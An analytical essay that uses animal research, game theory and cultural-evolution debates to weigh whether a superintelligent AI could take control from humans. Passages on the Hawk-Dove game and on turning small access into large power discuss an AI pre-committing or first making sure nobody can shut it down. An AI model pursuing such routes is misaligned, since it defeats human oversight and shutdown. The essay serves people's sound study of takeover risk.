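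The most elaborate device that chimpanzees have learned to use is probably a video game. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) navigate to find hidden fruit in a virtual environment*, Allritz, Call and colleagues (2022) tested six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo that had all used touchscreens before. The screen showed a square park, 100 metres across in the game, from the viewpoint of an invisible walker. When a chimpanzee touched a spot on the ground, the walker moved towards it. Each animal had 150 seconds to find four or five pieces of fruit under a particular tree.

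*Custom touch screen application used to study navigation in chimps* (2022) reports that all six chimpanzees learned to head for the tree, to find it from new starting points, and to try a second tree when the first had no fruit. Three found more efficient routes as they went on. The tests took only 14 to 18 days.

Earlier experiments suggest that cleverer species learn such games faster. Allritz and colleagues cite one in which four macaques needed more than 3,500 trials on average to master a simple cross-shaped maze on a screen. In another, four chimpanzees tackled up to seven kinds of virtual maze in 113 to 418 trials each, and one, Panzee, outperformed human adults in the most complex mazes. The mazes and training differed between the experiments, so the comparison is rough.

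The apes' teachers also did a lot to speed up their learning. *Training primates to forage in virtual 3D environments* (McEwen, Allritz and colleagues, 2024) describes how 20 chimpanzees and six orang-utans, some of which had never used a touchscreen, were taught the game. At first the trainers surrounded the walker with three rings of fruit, so that a touch almost anywhere on the screen led to fruit, and a person handed over a real piece each time. They called the apes by name and knocked on the back of the screen to keep them interested. Later, when an ape lost sight of the fruit or got stuck behind an obstacle, the trainer waited four seconds before taking over the controls and steering it back, then eight seconds, then twelve. In the last two stages the trainer gave only encouragement. The quickest apes mastered the basics in 16 days, on a device that people had made as easy as possible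 for them.

Chimpanzees understand something of what they see on a screen. In *Chimpanzees utilize video as reference in a spatiotemporally distant search*, they watched a video of someone hiding food and used it to look for the food in real containers. They may also see some virtual figures as having intentions. In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2026), six chimpanzees competed for virtual pigs and boars against virtual monkeys, a cube and a pyramid. The researchers made winning impossible for the chimpanzee in half of the trials. The chimpanzees often protested, usually by banging on the rival's image, and they did this much more to the monkeys than to the shapes. Sometimes they went over to bang on a monkey even when it was leaving the prey to them.

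Rapport Munro and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees saw the monkeys as agents with goals. If so, their protests were misdirected, because the monkeys only stood still or followed a fixed path, and people outside the game had decided that the chimpanzee would lose.

### Kanzi

The bonobo Kanzi, who died in 2025, needed less teaching to get started. When he was an infant, the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues were trying to teach his adoptive mother to communicate with a keyboard of lexigrams, abstract symbols that stand for words, but she made little progress. Kanzi, who had been playing around her, began to use the keyboard without any lessons. Later he also played video games, including *Pac-Man* and *Minecraft*, for treats.

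His case shows that an ape can learn to use a device by watching others, at least if it grows up among people who use the device all day. But he mostly used the lexigrams to ask for things, usually one or two symbols at a time, and researchers have long argued over how far this counts as language.

Kanzi could also make a tool. The archaeologist Nicholas Toth and his colleagues showed him how to strike sharp flakes from a stone, and he used the flakes to cut a cord and get at food. He then invented his own method, throwing the stone at a hard floor. But a keyboard is far more complex than a stone flake, and people designed and replaced the keyboards he used.

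### Why the apes stayed users

The published accounts of these experiments describe apes operating devices that people built, programmed, repaired and stocked with food. They don't describe an ape repairing or building a screen, finding a new purpose for one, or training another ape to use it. The apes had little opportunity to do these things, which weakens the accounts as evidence that they couldn't. In Kyoto a translucent panel stopped the chimpanzees from hitting the screen hard, in Leipzig the monitor stood outside their room, and no ape was ever rewarded for a repair such as reconnecting a loose cable.

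Still, the chimpanzees probably lacked more than opportunity. Schooling and supply limited the soldier, but Ayumu had plenty of both. He was using a touchscreen by the age of four and had patient teachers for years, yet he still found it hard to count past 10. Another decade of lessons probably wouldn't have made him a technician.

Capacity also affects how much a user can get out of the same access. The computers in Kyoto were ordinary PCs running Windows. Ayumu got one scrap of food from them for each correct answer, while a student who reached the keyboard might have made the feeder empty all 50 compartments. A student shut in the booth without a keyboard could have talked someone into opening the door. This supports people who expect an AI takeover, because it suggests that a better mind can turn a little access into a lot. But a better mind wouldn't have helped the student make a new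 feeder or grow the raisins.

### Who is the chimpanzee?

An AI runs on machines that humans make, power and repair, and humans can turn those machines off however well the AI performs. Sceptics can therefore compare it to a chimpanzee using a touchscreen, though the comparison probably makes its dependence look too permanent. A chimpanzee can't read about how the touchscreen works. An AI that can read engineering documents and write software is more like the soldier with a crew to teach him, and it might learn to do some of its makers' work.

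People who fear a superintelligence can compare humanity to the chimpanzees. A far more capable mind might give us medicines and machines with simple controls, and we might use them happily without any human knowing how they worked. Its designs would determine what we could ask for and what we got. The chimpanzees who lost to the virtual monkeys had no way to find out that the contest was rigged. They were safe because the researchers wanted them to be. They could stop playing when they liked, and they got their meals whether they played or not.

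People already depend on devices they don't understand, such as phones, but someone understands each part of a phone. Humans can also ask how a product works, test it, and pass on what they find. Whether this would be enough depends on whether a superintelligence's inventions would be hard for us in the way a tank is hard for the soldier, or in the way a computer is hard for Ayumu. The ape experiments can't settle that, because apes don't have engineers or language like ours.

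Chimpanzees that use touchscreens have the same weakness as evidence about a takeover as the comparison between humans and gorillas, because the cleverer side already owned the buildings, the food and the electricity. They illustrate what life may be like for the less capable side after a takeover, but not how a clever newcomer who owned nothing would achieve one.

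## Do cleverer animals dominate less clever ones?

If humans control what happens to chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, then other clever species should also control less clever ones. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this with chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably the cleverer of the two, but leopards quite often kill them. Chimpanzees haven't got rid of the leopards or reshaped the forest to suit themselves. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which clever animals are safe from less clever ones, wipe out those that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem.

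The post's explanation is that humans have crossed a threshold. Animals above it beat animals below it, while differences between animals on the same side matter much less. If this is right, a superintelligence might need to cross another threshold to dominate us. The writer can imagine what that might involve, but considers it an open question whether another threshold exists and sees no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that it does.

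Leopards, which eat chimpanzees, are a good counterexample to the rule that cleverer animals dominate less clever ones. But eating one chimpanzee gives a leopard no lasting control over the others, so neither species dominates the other. The post gives no figures for how often leopards kill chimpanzees.

### Where the threshold might be

Commenters on the post disagreed about the threshold. One put it at the ability to make better weapons than other animals are born with. This commenter argued that human intelligence wouldn't make up for the drawbacks of such a big brain on a planet where animals had much more dangerous natural weapons and there was no metal for guns. Another thought a bow and arrow would be enough, and a third thought shelter and stored food came first and made weapons possible.

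The weapons theory fits the case of the leopard well. A chimpanzee's intelligence doesn't give it anything that can reliably beat claws and teeth, but a slightly more intelligent animal that can make a spear is suddenly much safer. On this theory, though, the threshold depends on what the surroundings offer as well as on intelligence. An AI could cross another such threshold only if there were weapons that humans couldn't make or defend against, and if it could get the materials for them.

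Other commenters thought that cooperation and teaching mattered more. Humans remember a great deal, work together in huge numbers and pass on what they learn to their children. Ants also cooperate well, and one commenter could imagine them winning if they had bigger brains. Another claimed that an individual human is hardly cleverer than a chimpanzee, and that the whole difference lies in how reliably humans imitate each other. This commenter argued that a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, so an AI could accumulate knowledge faster than we do but could never be to us what we are to chimpanzees.

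This goes too far. Ayumu still struggled to count past 10 after years of patient teaching at his touchscreen, so individual capacity must matter too. Speed could also make more difference than "only" suggests. Another commenter imagined waking up for one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual, and expected to be overwhelmed after a few of those days. That person would be living about 30 times more slowly, a small difference compared with the ones people expect between humans and a superintelligence.

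All these theories explain a single case, because only humans have combined intelligence with organisation on such a scale, as one reply pointed out. Nobody can compare several species that crossed the threshold to see what they had in common, or work out from one threshold where the next would be. One suggestion for the next was the ability to live indefinitely and make copies of oneself. Humans can't do this at all, so it would be a difference in kind, but there is no animal we could study to learn how much of an advantage it would give. This is too little evidence either to rule out another threshold or to count on one.

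### Animals in new places

Biologists have many cases for comparing other animals with each other. People have released animals outside their native ranges hundreds of times, and the animals had to find unfamiliar food and avoid unfamiliar predators. If intelligence is generally useful, cleverer species should survive these introductions more often.

*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 66 mammal species. Larger animals have larger brains, so the researchers measured how far each species' brain was above or below the size expected for its body weight. They counted an introduction as a success if it led to a lasting population, which happened in 343 of 446 cases (77 per cent).

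Species with relatively large brains succeeded more often. The estimated effect was 1.45 in log odds (standard error 0.64), so one unit of relative brain size multiplied the odds of success by about four (*e* to the power 1.45). For a species with an average chance of success, that would be a rise from 77 to about 93 per cent. However, one unit is a big difference, since it means a brain at least 2.7 times the expected size. The estimate is also imprecise, and the data are compatible with multiplying the odds by anything from about 1.2 to 15.

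The number of animals released also mattered, and the evidence for this was stronger than for brain size. The estimated effect of brain size rose to 1.94 after accounting for the number released and how many kinds of habitat a species normally uses, so larger releases don't explain the advantage of bigger brains.

A 2005 study of 645 introductions of 195 bird species had already found the same result. *Smart Moves* extends the pattern to amphibians and reptiles. In six of seven regions, species with relatively large brains tended to succeed more often. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food was scarce and a large brain uses a lot of energy.

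The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order* reports no evidence that bigger-brained parrots were more likely to establish breeding populations in the United States, though how long ago a species first arrived did matter. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* reports that bird families with larger brains were no more likely to have members on remote islands. Crows and parrots have settled on such islands, but so have pigeons and rails, which have small brains.

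These studies suggest that intelligence helps an animal cope with a new place. This gives the takeover argument some support, because the newcomers had no technology and little relevant knowledge. But surviving is much easier than dominating. A deer that settles in a new country counts as a success even if it always has to flee from dogs. The mammals and birds in the introduction studies also didn't reach their new homes by being clever, because people took them there.

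### Animals in danger

Cleverer species may not be better at avoiding extinction. In *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*, Abelson (2016) found that mammals with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered, especially if their bodies were small. Live Science's *Big-Brained Mammals at Greatest Risk of Extinction* reports that he examined 1,679 animals from 160 species. The pygmy raccoon of Cozumel, an island off Mexico, had the largest brain for its size and is critically endangered. Abelson also looked at a second set of more than 600 species from around the world, according to Inquirer's *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct*.

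Large brains may put mammals at risk of extinction because they need a lot of energy, rather than because being clever is itself dangerous. Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports that the cause isn't clear, but that this energy demand is one likely problem. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses nearly 20 per cent of its energy. An animal with a large brain has to eat more or save energy elsewhere, which is hard when food runs short.

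*Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) examines how brain size is connected to extinction risk in 474 species. It uses path analysis, a method that separates a direct link between two traits from one that runs through other traits. Bigger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies and wean their young later. These traits are linked to a higher risk of extinction, probably because slow breeders can't easily replace the animals that people kill.

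Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues criticise Abelson for leaving out other traits that affect both brain size and extinction risk. Once they allowed for such traits, they found no sign that a bigger brain either helped or harmed mammals in general. In a separate model of the same species, the estimated direct effect of brain size on risk was 0.41, but the plausible range ran from −1.07 to 2.11, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. In primates, however, bigger brains went with higher risk even after the researchers allowed for slow breeding.

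Large brains seem to have been more useful in the past. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed sharply and human hunters spread around the world. The survivors had brains 83 per cent larger than extinct species of similar size. The difference fell to 53 per cent after allowing for the broad group each species belonged to, and to 14 per cent after allowing for the whole family tree. Much of the raw difference therefore reflects the loss of entire groups with small brains, such as the giant ground sloths. Even so, models that included brain size predicted extinctions better than models that used body size alone.

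According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, Abelson also found that doubling brain size considerably reduced the odds of extinction for most carnivore species over the past 40 million years, though not for the largest tenth.

A good brain may help an animal learn to avoid hunters with spears but not help it survive the bulldozing of its habitat. Abelson told Discovery News, in an article republished by Live Science, that there is "no cognitive solution" for mammals whose forest is being bulldozed. Dembitzer and colleagues excluded extinctions from the past 500 years because modern technology may have caused them. This explanation is plausible, but the results may instead depend on which species researchers choose. Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive* describes an earlier analysis of 147 North American mammals, in which Abelson found that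 small species with big brains were *less* likely to be endangered.

If the explanation is right, we have reason to doubt that human cleverness would protect us from a superintelligence. When people clear a forest, the cleverest animal in it isn't much safer than the others, though the people have chainsaws as well as greater intelligence.

### How good a measure is brain size?

These studies used brain size as a proxy for intelligence and did not test the animals' intelligence directly. Biologists use brain size because they can measure it in thousands of species, including extinct ones, whose skulls show roughly how big the brain was. Relative brain size is correlated with some abilities that people mean by intelligence, such as inventing new behaviour and using tools. But a brain also controls movement and the senses, so an animal may have a large one because it needs to process a lot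 of sound or smell.

In the study of introduced mammals, brain size relative to body size predicted success, but absolute brain size had no detectable effect. However, Sol and colleagues cite research on primates in which absolute brain size was the better predictor of cognitive ability. If that is true of mammals generally, the measure that predicts success in a new place may not be the best measure of intelligence.

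These weaknesses could hide a strong effect of intelligence as easily as they could create a false one. The studies also cover only the range between the least and most clever wild animals, so even a perfect measure wouldn't show what happens far outside that range.

### Strength in numbers

Sometimes the side with more fighters wins. Researchers reported in 2021 that they had twice seen large parties of chimpanzees attack smaller groups of gorillas in Loango National Park, Gabon, in 2019. An infant gorilla died each time. An adult male gorilla is far bigger than any chimpanzee, but the chimpanzees outnumbered the gorillas and acted together. Both species are clever, and the attacks can be explained without assuming a large difference in intelligence between them.

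Animals need some intelligence to cooperate in an attack, so the advantage of numbers depends partly on brains. But a species can have larger brains at the expense of numbers, or the reverse. Barbary macaques and siamangs, a kind of gibbon, both weigh about 11 kilograms on average and have similar diets. The siamang has the larger brain, at 123 grams against 95, but the British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* puts its average density at only 14 per square kilometre, against 36 for the macaque. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite a similar trade-off in a breeding experiment, where guppies bred for large brains had 19 per cent fewer young than guppies bred for small ones.

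An AI wouldn't face this trade-off in the same form, because a copy is as capable as the original from the moment it starts and doesn't need to be raised. Each copy needs a computer and electricity, though, so the number an AI could run would still depend on how much hardware it could access.

### The cat and the emus

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski gives several animal examples in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk that pokes fun at Nick Bostrom's argument. In one, Stephen Hawking, who was brilliant but almost completely paralysed, wants to put his cat in its carrier. However well he understood cats, he couldn't talk one into a box. Ceglowski thinks an AI would be in a similar position at first, because it would sit on a server and have to persuade people to act for it. If the difference in intelligence were large enough, it might understand people no better than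 we understand cats.

Hawking could have asked an assistant to pick up the cat, so he didn't need to persuade it. Likewise, an AI would need only enough people or machines to act for it against everyone else. It would also have a much better way to influence people than Hawking had to influence a cat, because humans use language and have written an enormous amount about what motivates them.

Ceglowski then gives the task to Albert Einstein, who in his telling was burly and could grab the cat. He argues that Einstein would have to use brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and that the cat might put up a good fight. But people all over the world get cats to the vet every day, using thick gloves and towels or hiding the carrier until the last moment. These tricks take some intelligence as well as force and manufactured tools like towels. An owner who fails one day can also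 try a different method the next.

Ceglowski's best-known example is the Emu War. In late 1932, the Australian government sent a few soldiers with two machine guns to shoot emus that were damaging wheat in Western Australia. The birds scattered, and the soldiers killed far too few to solve the problem before the government ended the campaign. Ceglowski jokes that the emus took up guerrilla tactics and that Australia has never recovered, but he uses the story to argue that even organised groups of humans with modern weapons can fail against much less intelligent creatures.

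The emus survived the soldiers' campaign, but people still decide where they may live. Bounties later gave local hunters a reason to keep shooting emus, and fences kept the birds out of the wheat. These methods worked much better than the machine guns. People could see why the first plan had failed and choose another, whereas no emu could invent a way to cut a fence.

The story does suggest that an intelligent side can begin with a bad plan, especially against an opponent it has never fought. The Australians could recover from theirs because the emus couldn't strike back or cut off their supplies. They lost some wheat and had years to find a better plan. An AI whose first attempt at a takeover failed would be fighting people who now knew what it was trying to do and might be able to turn it off. It would have fewer attempts than the Australians had, and its intelligence would have to make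 up for that.

### Why the calculating side may back down

People who expect the cleverer side to win often cite chess or Go, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. A reply to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that most real conflicts are different, because both sides can lose badly by fighting and may have to deal with each other again. A stag, for example, will often give way to a rival without a fight.

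John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk-Dove game in 1973 to explain such restraint. Suppose two animals want the same food. A "Hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt. A "Dove" makes a show of wanting the food but retreats if the other attacks. If the food is worth 4 points and an injury costs 10, an animal can expect these payoffs:

| | The other is a Hawk | The other is a Dove |
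|---|---|---|
| It is a Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| It is a Dove | 0 | 2 |

When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 points or losing 10, for an average of −3. Two Doves average 2 points each, because they share the food or are equally likely to get it. A Hawk takes all 4 points from a Dove, which gets nothing but is unhurt.

Neither type takes over the population. Hawks do very well when they are rare, because they mostly meet Doves, but once they are common they mostly injure each other. With these numbers, the population settles at 40 per cent Hawks, where both types average 1.2 points. More generally, the stable share of Hawks is the value of the food divided by the loss from injury, as long as that loss is greater than the food's value. Natural selection produces this balance without the animals having to work it out.

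When the players can think, the same payoffs describe the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If one player makes it impossible for himself to back down, and the other can see this, she must choose between fighting for −3 and retreating for 0. If she is rational, she retreats, and he takes all 4 points. In the commenter's words, "stupid can beat smart", because he wins by giving up a choice and needs very little intelligence to follow the one course he has left.

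During the Cold War, people made a similar case for automatic retaliation against a nuclear attack. Once attacked, a government would gain nothing by striking back, so an enemy might doubt that it would. The threat would be more convincing if a machine were certain to carry it out. In the same way, people might deter an AI by committing in advance to shut down its data centres at the first sign of a takeover, however much the shutdown harmed them.

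This works only if the AI knows about the commitment and believes it. People would also have to commit first. An AI that thought much faster might commit itself before they had agreed on anything, leaving them to choose between a disastrous fight and giving way.

Intelligence could also change the payoffs. In the table, a fight is equally dangerous for both sides. Suppose the cleverer player finds a way to win every fight without getting hurt. She now gains 4 points by fighting and nothing by retreating, so she has no reason to back down, and her stubborn opponent gets injured. An AI would be in her position if it could first make sure nobody could shut it down. The Hawk-Dove game shows why a cleverer side might give way to an opponent that can still hurt it, but not whether intelligence would be enough to disarm that opponent.

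## Did humans gain power through intelligence or accumulated knowledge?

Leopards still kill chimpanzees, but people decide which forests leopards can live in. The usual explanation, as *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes it, is that general intelligence is the most powerful adaptation evolution has ever produced. One sign of that power is the rise in human lifespans from roughly 30 years before farming to over 70 today.

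Most of that rise came in the past two centuries, though, and brains can't have changed much in that time. People learned to vaccinate children and keep sewage out of drinking water, and taught others to do the same. A rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what any individual could work out alone. If our power over chimpanzees came mostly from cumulative culture, people who expect an AI takeover may have drawn the wrong lesson from human history, and a better brain might not give an AI the same kind of power over us.

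Nearly everyone thinks that both intelligence and accumulated knowledge matter. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* counts cultural learning as part of general intelligence, and Carlsmith includes inherited culture and technology in his account of human power. The main disagreement is about how much a far better mind would gain if it started with the same knowledge as everyone else.

### The ratchet

Many animals learn from each other. Young birds pick up songs, and some chimpanzees learn to crack nuts or fish for termites. But according to *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), these traditions don't build on themselves, and humans are probably the only species with cumulative culture. Some biologists now dispute this. Even copying and invention together may not be enough to produce cumulative culture. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, which can move forward but can't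 slip back. An improvement has to be passed on accurately enough for someone else to improve it further.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known defender of the view that humans gained power through accumulated knowledge, which he set out in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that technology owes little to individual genius. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as happened with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, because the ideas they needed were already in circulation. People also often build a technology before they understand why it works. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, which physicists discovered partly by studying those engines.

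Lost explorers provide vivid evidence that humans gained power through accumulated knowledge. In 1861, Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate fish and cakes of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground into flour. They shared both with the explorers until Burke drove some of them away with a gunshot. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but Wills wrote in his diary that he was getting weaker despite eating plenty of it.

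Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha seem to have prepared it in a way that removed much of the danger. Burke and Wills were dead by early July, and scurvy and hunger may also have contributed to their deaths. Their companion John King went to the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

Henrich tells a similar story about Isaac Strain, an American lieutenant who led 27 men into the forests of Panama in 1854 to look for a canal route. They ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make another. They repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a toad, in a forest where monkeys with much smaller brains lived comfortably. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

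Both groups had normal human capacity but lacked local knowledge. However clever they were, they would hardly have discovered vitamin B1 in ten weeks. But smarter explorers might have noticed that the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo differently, and would probably have avoided shooting at the people who knew how to prepare it. King survived because he gained access to their knowledge. The stories are also about survival rather than domination. The builders of the Panama Canal, which opened sixty years after Strain's expedition, had no better brains than Strain, but they had steam shovels and knew that mosquitoes spread yellow fever.

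### How culture may have built the brain

Henrich doesn't treat the brain as unimportant. He thinks it grew because of culture, through a feedback that runs roughly as follows:

1. Well over a million years ago, changes in their surroundings made it more worthwhile for some of our ancestors to learn from each other. They didn't need a new gene for this, because all great apes do it to some extent.
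2. They copied whoever seemed most successful, so useful tricks outlived the individuals who discovered them, and the group's knowledge began to grow.
3. Once there was a lot worth learning, those who learned it well had more surviving children. Natural selection therefore favoured larger brains that could store more, and a better sense of whom to copy.
4. Their descendants could learn and pass on even more, which made it still more valuable to be a good learner.

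Accumulated knowledge also changed our bodies. Cooking does some of the work of digestion, so humans evolved short colons, small stomachs and weak jaws, and most of us would now struggle to live without cooked food. Henrich also argues that large, well-connected populations, which he calls "collective brains", accumulate knowledge faster because more people can make a discovery and more can hear about it.

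On this account, capacity comes partly from knowledge. *A Theory of Intelligences* (2023) also attributes human intelligence to both slow changes in the brain and faster changes in culture. An ape that couldn't learn much from others would never get past the second step, so the brain still matters at every step.

Orangutans provide a small test of the idea that learning from others also makes a species better at thinking alone. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where they were kept under similar conditions. The Sumatrans solved problems better and explored more cautiously. This fits the idea, but with only two species, any other difference in their history might explain the result.

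### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations for human abilities. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by similar margins at every kind of task. If our main advantage is a gift for learning from others, children at some age should do only as well as apes on physical problems but already be ahead on social ones.

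The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of 10, and 32 orangutans. Each took three to five hours to complete 16 tasks. In the physical tasks, they tracked a hidden reward as cups moved, compared quantities of food, or chose a tool that would work. In the social tasks, they watched someone open a tube and tried to do the same, followed a person's gaze, or worked out what someone was trying and failing to do.

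Children and chimpanzees were right about 68 per cent of the time on the physical tasks, and orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 per cent and the two ape species 33 to 36 per cent. The chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick to reach a reward, but the children did better on three tasks that required them to judge cause and effect before acting.

In a follow-up by Wobber and colleagues (2014), children were ahead on social tasks at age two and further ahead by four. Tomasello (2007), who worked on the 2007 experiment, argues that human thinking is different because of the ability to learn through other people and work with them, "not more individual brainpower."

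The experiment can't show that much, because it compared toddlers with mostly older chimpanzees. A human adult would surely beat a chimpanzee at most of the physical tasks, but nobody knows how much of the improvement from toddler to adult comes from growing up and how much from being taught. The children had also been talking for about a year, so they had already absorbed some culture. The experimenters were human, which may have made their gestures easier for the children to read.

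The tests may also be poor at detecting differences between other animals. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which have smaller brains than apes, and their results were largely comparable to those of apes. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on spatial tasks and tool use, but on none of the social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Brain size may matter less than people assume, but Schmitt and colleagues warn that the original team designed the tests to pick up specifically human skills. If monkeys and ravens can score as well as chimpanzees, then similar scores for toddlers and chimpanzees are weaker evidence that the two reason equally well about physical things.

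The large social difference is harder to explain away. But learning well from others is itself an ability, so this result doesn't favour knowledge over intelligence. It suggests that this ability was the part of intelligence that gave humans their start.

### Did Tasmania lose its technology?

If technology depends on many people copying each other, a small and isolated group should lose some of it. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools. When Europeans arrived, the islanders also had no fish hooks or fitted winter clothing, and far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland.

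Henrich's model explains how a loss could happen without any change in people's brains. Suppose that *N* people all try to copy the most skilled member of their group. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount *α*. But the results vary, with a spread of *β*, and occasionally someone does better than the expert. In each generation, the group's average skill then changes by

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.58)

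where 0.58 comes from the shape of the distribution that Henrich assumed. The skill survives only if *N* is at least *e* to the power (*α*/*β* − 0.58). If *α* is seven times *β*, the group needs about 600 learners. If the skill is harder to copy, and *α* is eight times *β*, it needs about 1,700. A shrinking group would therefore lose its most difficult skills first and keep the easy ones.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size doesn't explain such changes. They objected that everyone in the model copies the best person in the group, whereas children in foraging societies learn a great deal from their parents. They also found that larger groups of foragers don't consistently have more complex tools. People may need different tools because they face different climates and dangers. Someone who lives well on seals and shellfish may have little reason to make a fish hook,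 and some mainland tools may never have reached Tasmania.

Henrich and his supporters have defended the model, and the dispute is unresolved. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that isolation destroys technology, but the idea of cumulative culture doesn't depend on it. The islanders could have had good reasons to give up bone tools and still have learned everything else they knew from earlier generations.

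### Were early humans as weak as chimpanzees?

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, uses this history to challenge the takeover argument in *Better without AI*. He complains that people who write about AI risk assume superintelligence would bring superpowers, but seldom examine which powers it would bring or how. They often cite our power over chimpanzees as support. Chapman replies that humans weren't more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says humans began to accumulate technologies that made a big difference only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't depend on any improvement in the brain.

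This is exaggerated. Long before farming, people had fire and spears and had spread from Africa to Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. Many large mammals died out as human hunters spread, although the climate was changing too. But these early successes also depended on skills that people learned from each other, so Chapman's main point largely holds even with his dates corrected. People with much the same brains have lived with stone scrapers and with power stations, so the brain can't explain the difference in technology.

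Intelligence could still explain the difference between people and chimpanzees, which had just as many years to accumulate knowledge and still fish for termites with sticks. Chapman only compares early humans with modern ones, which shows how much knowledge matters to creatures with similar brains. People who expect a takeover often only compare humans with chimpanzees, which shows that time alone isn't enough.

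The long delay would also be more reassuring if an AI had to repeat it. Humans had to discover everything from fire to algebra for themselves, but an AI built today arrives after that work has been done.

### A step that nobody can repeat

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that the two most important differences between humans and chimpanzees are that humans have symbolic language, which led to science, and technology that improves over generations. Chimpanzees have neither. Going from nothing to something is a "zero-to-one" step, and Vinding argues that nobody can take it again. An AI could have better physics or harvest more energy, but it would be improving on what humans already have.

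He concludes that humans could understand a superintelligence much better than chimpanzees understand us, since we know something about physics, computation and economics, which would apply to it too. He also concludes that because our power came from interactions between people over thousands of years, we shouldn't expect a change inside one machine to produce a similar leap by itself.

Vinding also doubts that the best humans are as far from perfection as people imagine. In chess, a beginner is rated about 300, the highest rating a human has reached is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. The gap between the beginner and the best human is over three times the gap between the best human and perfection. Vinding acknowledges that chess is just one limited game. Still, the best human could expect to score only about 1.5 per cent of the points against a perfect player.

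The wider argument has the same problem. Vinding gives good reasons to think that an AI wouldn't differ from us the way we differ from chimpanzees, but it may not need that kind of advantage to defeat us. One human society can conquer another even when both have language and improving technology. A difference in learning speed could also produce an enormous gap in knowledge. Suppose humans double their useful knowledge every 20 years, while an AI doubles its own every year. After 20 years, we would have twice as much as before, and the AI about a million times as much.

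Those numbers are invented, and Vinding would object to the assumption behind them. He thinks that what we know about economic growth makes a sudden leap by one AI unlikely. An AI might instead join the human economy and speed up everyone's progress, including the progress of people trying to control it. So the danger depends partly on whether an AI could accumulate knowledge separately from us and keep it to itself. Vinding doesn't think this justifies complacency.

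Nor does calling language a zero-to-one step prove that it was the last one. The ability to copy a whole mind might be another.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. He argued that a mind is always part of a larger system that includes its body, surroundings and culture, so nobody can make it arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. If the brain were decisive, he added, people with exceptional IQs would already have exceptional power. In his view, human intelligence lies mostly outside our heads, in books, computers and institutions. He expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI, and thought no single AI could then do the same alone.

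Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one would happen.

Chollet had cited feral children, who grow up without human company and often never learn to speak. Yudkowsky compared them to animals that grow up in the dark. The visual cortex develops badly without light in childhood, but this doesn't mean light contains the ability to see. Evolution could rely on light being present, and also on children having adults around them. Feral children are poor evidence in any case, because many suffered severe neglect and some may have had disabilities from birth.

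Yudkowsky replied that people with exceptional IQs differ too little from everyone else to show what a much better mind could do. Even Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. He also asked why Chollet's argument wouldn't rule out humans, since chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and this didn't stop another species from becoming much more capable.

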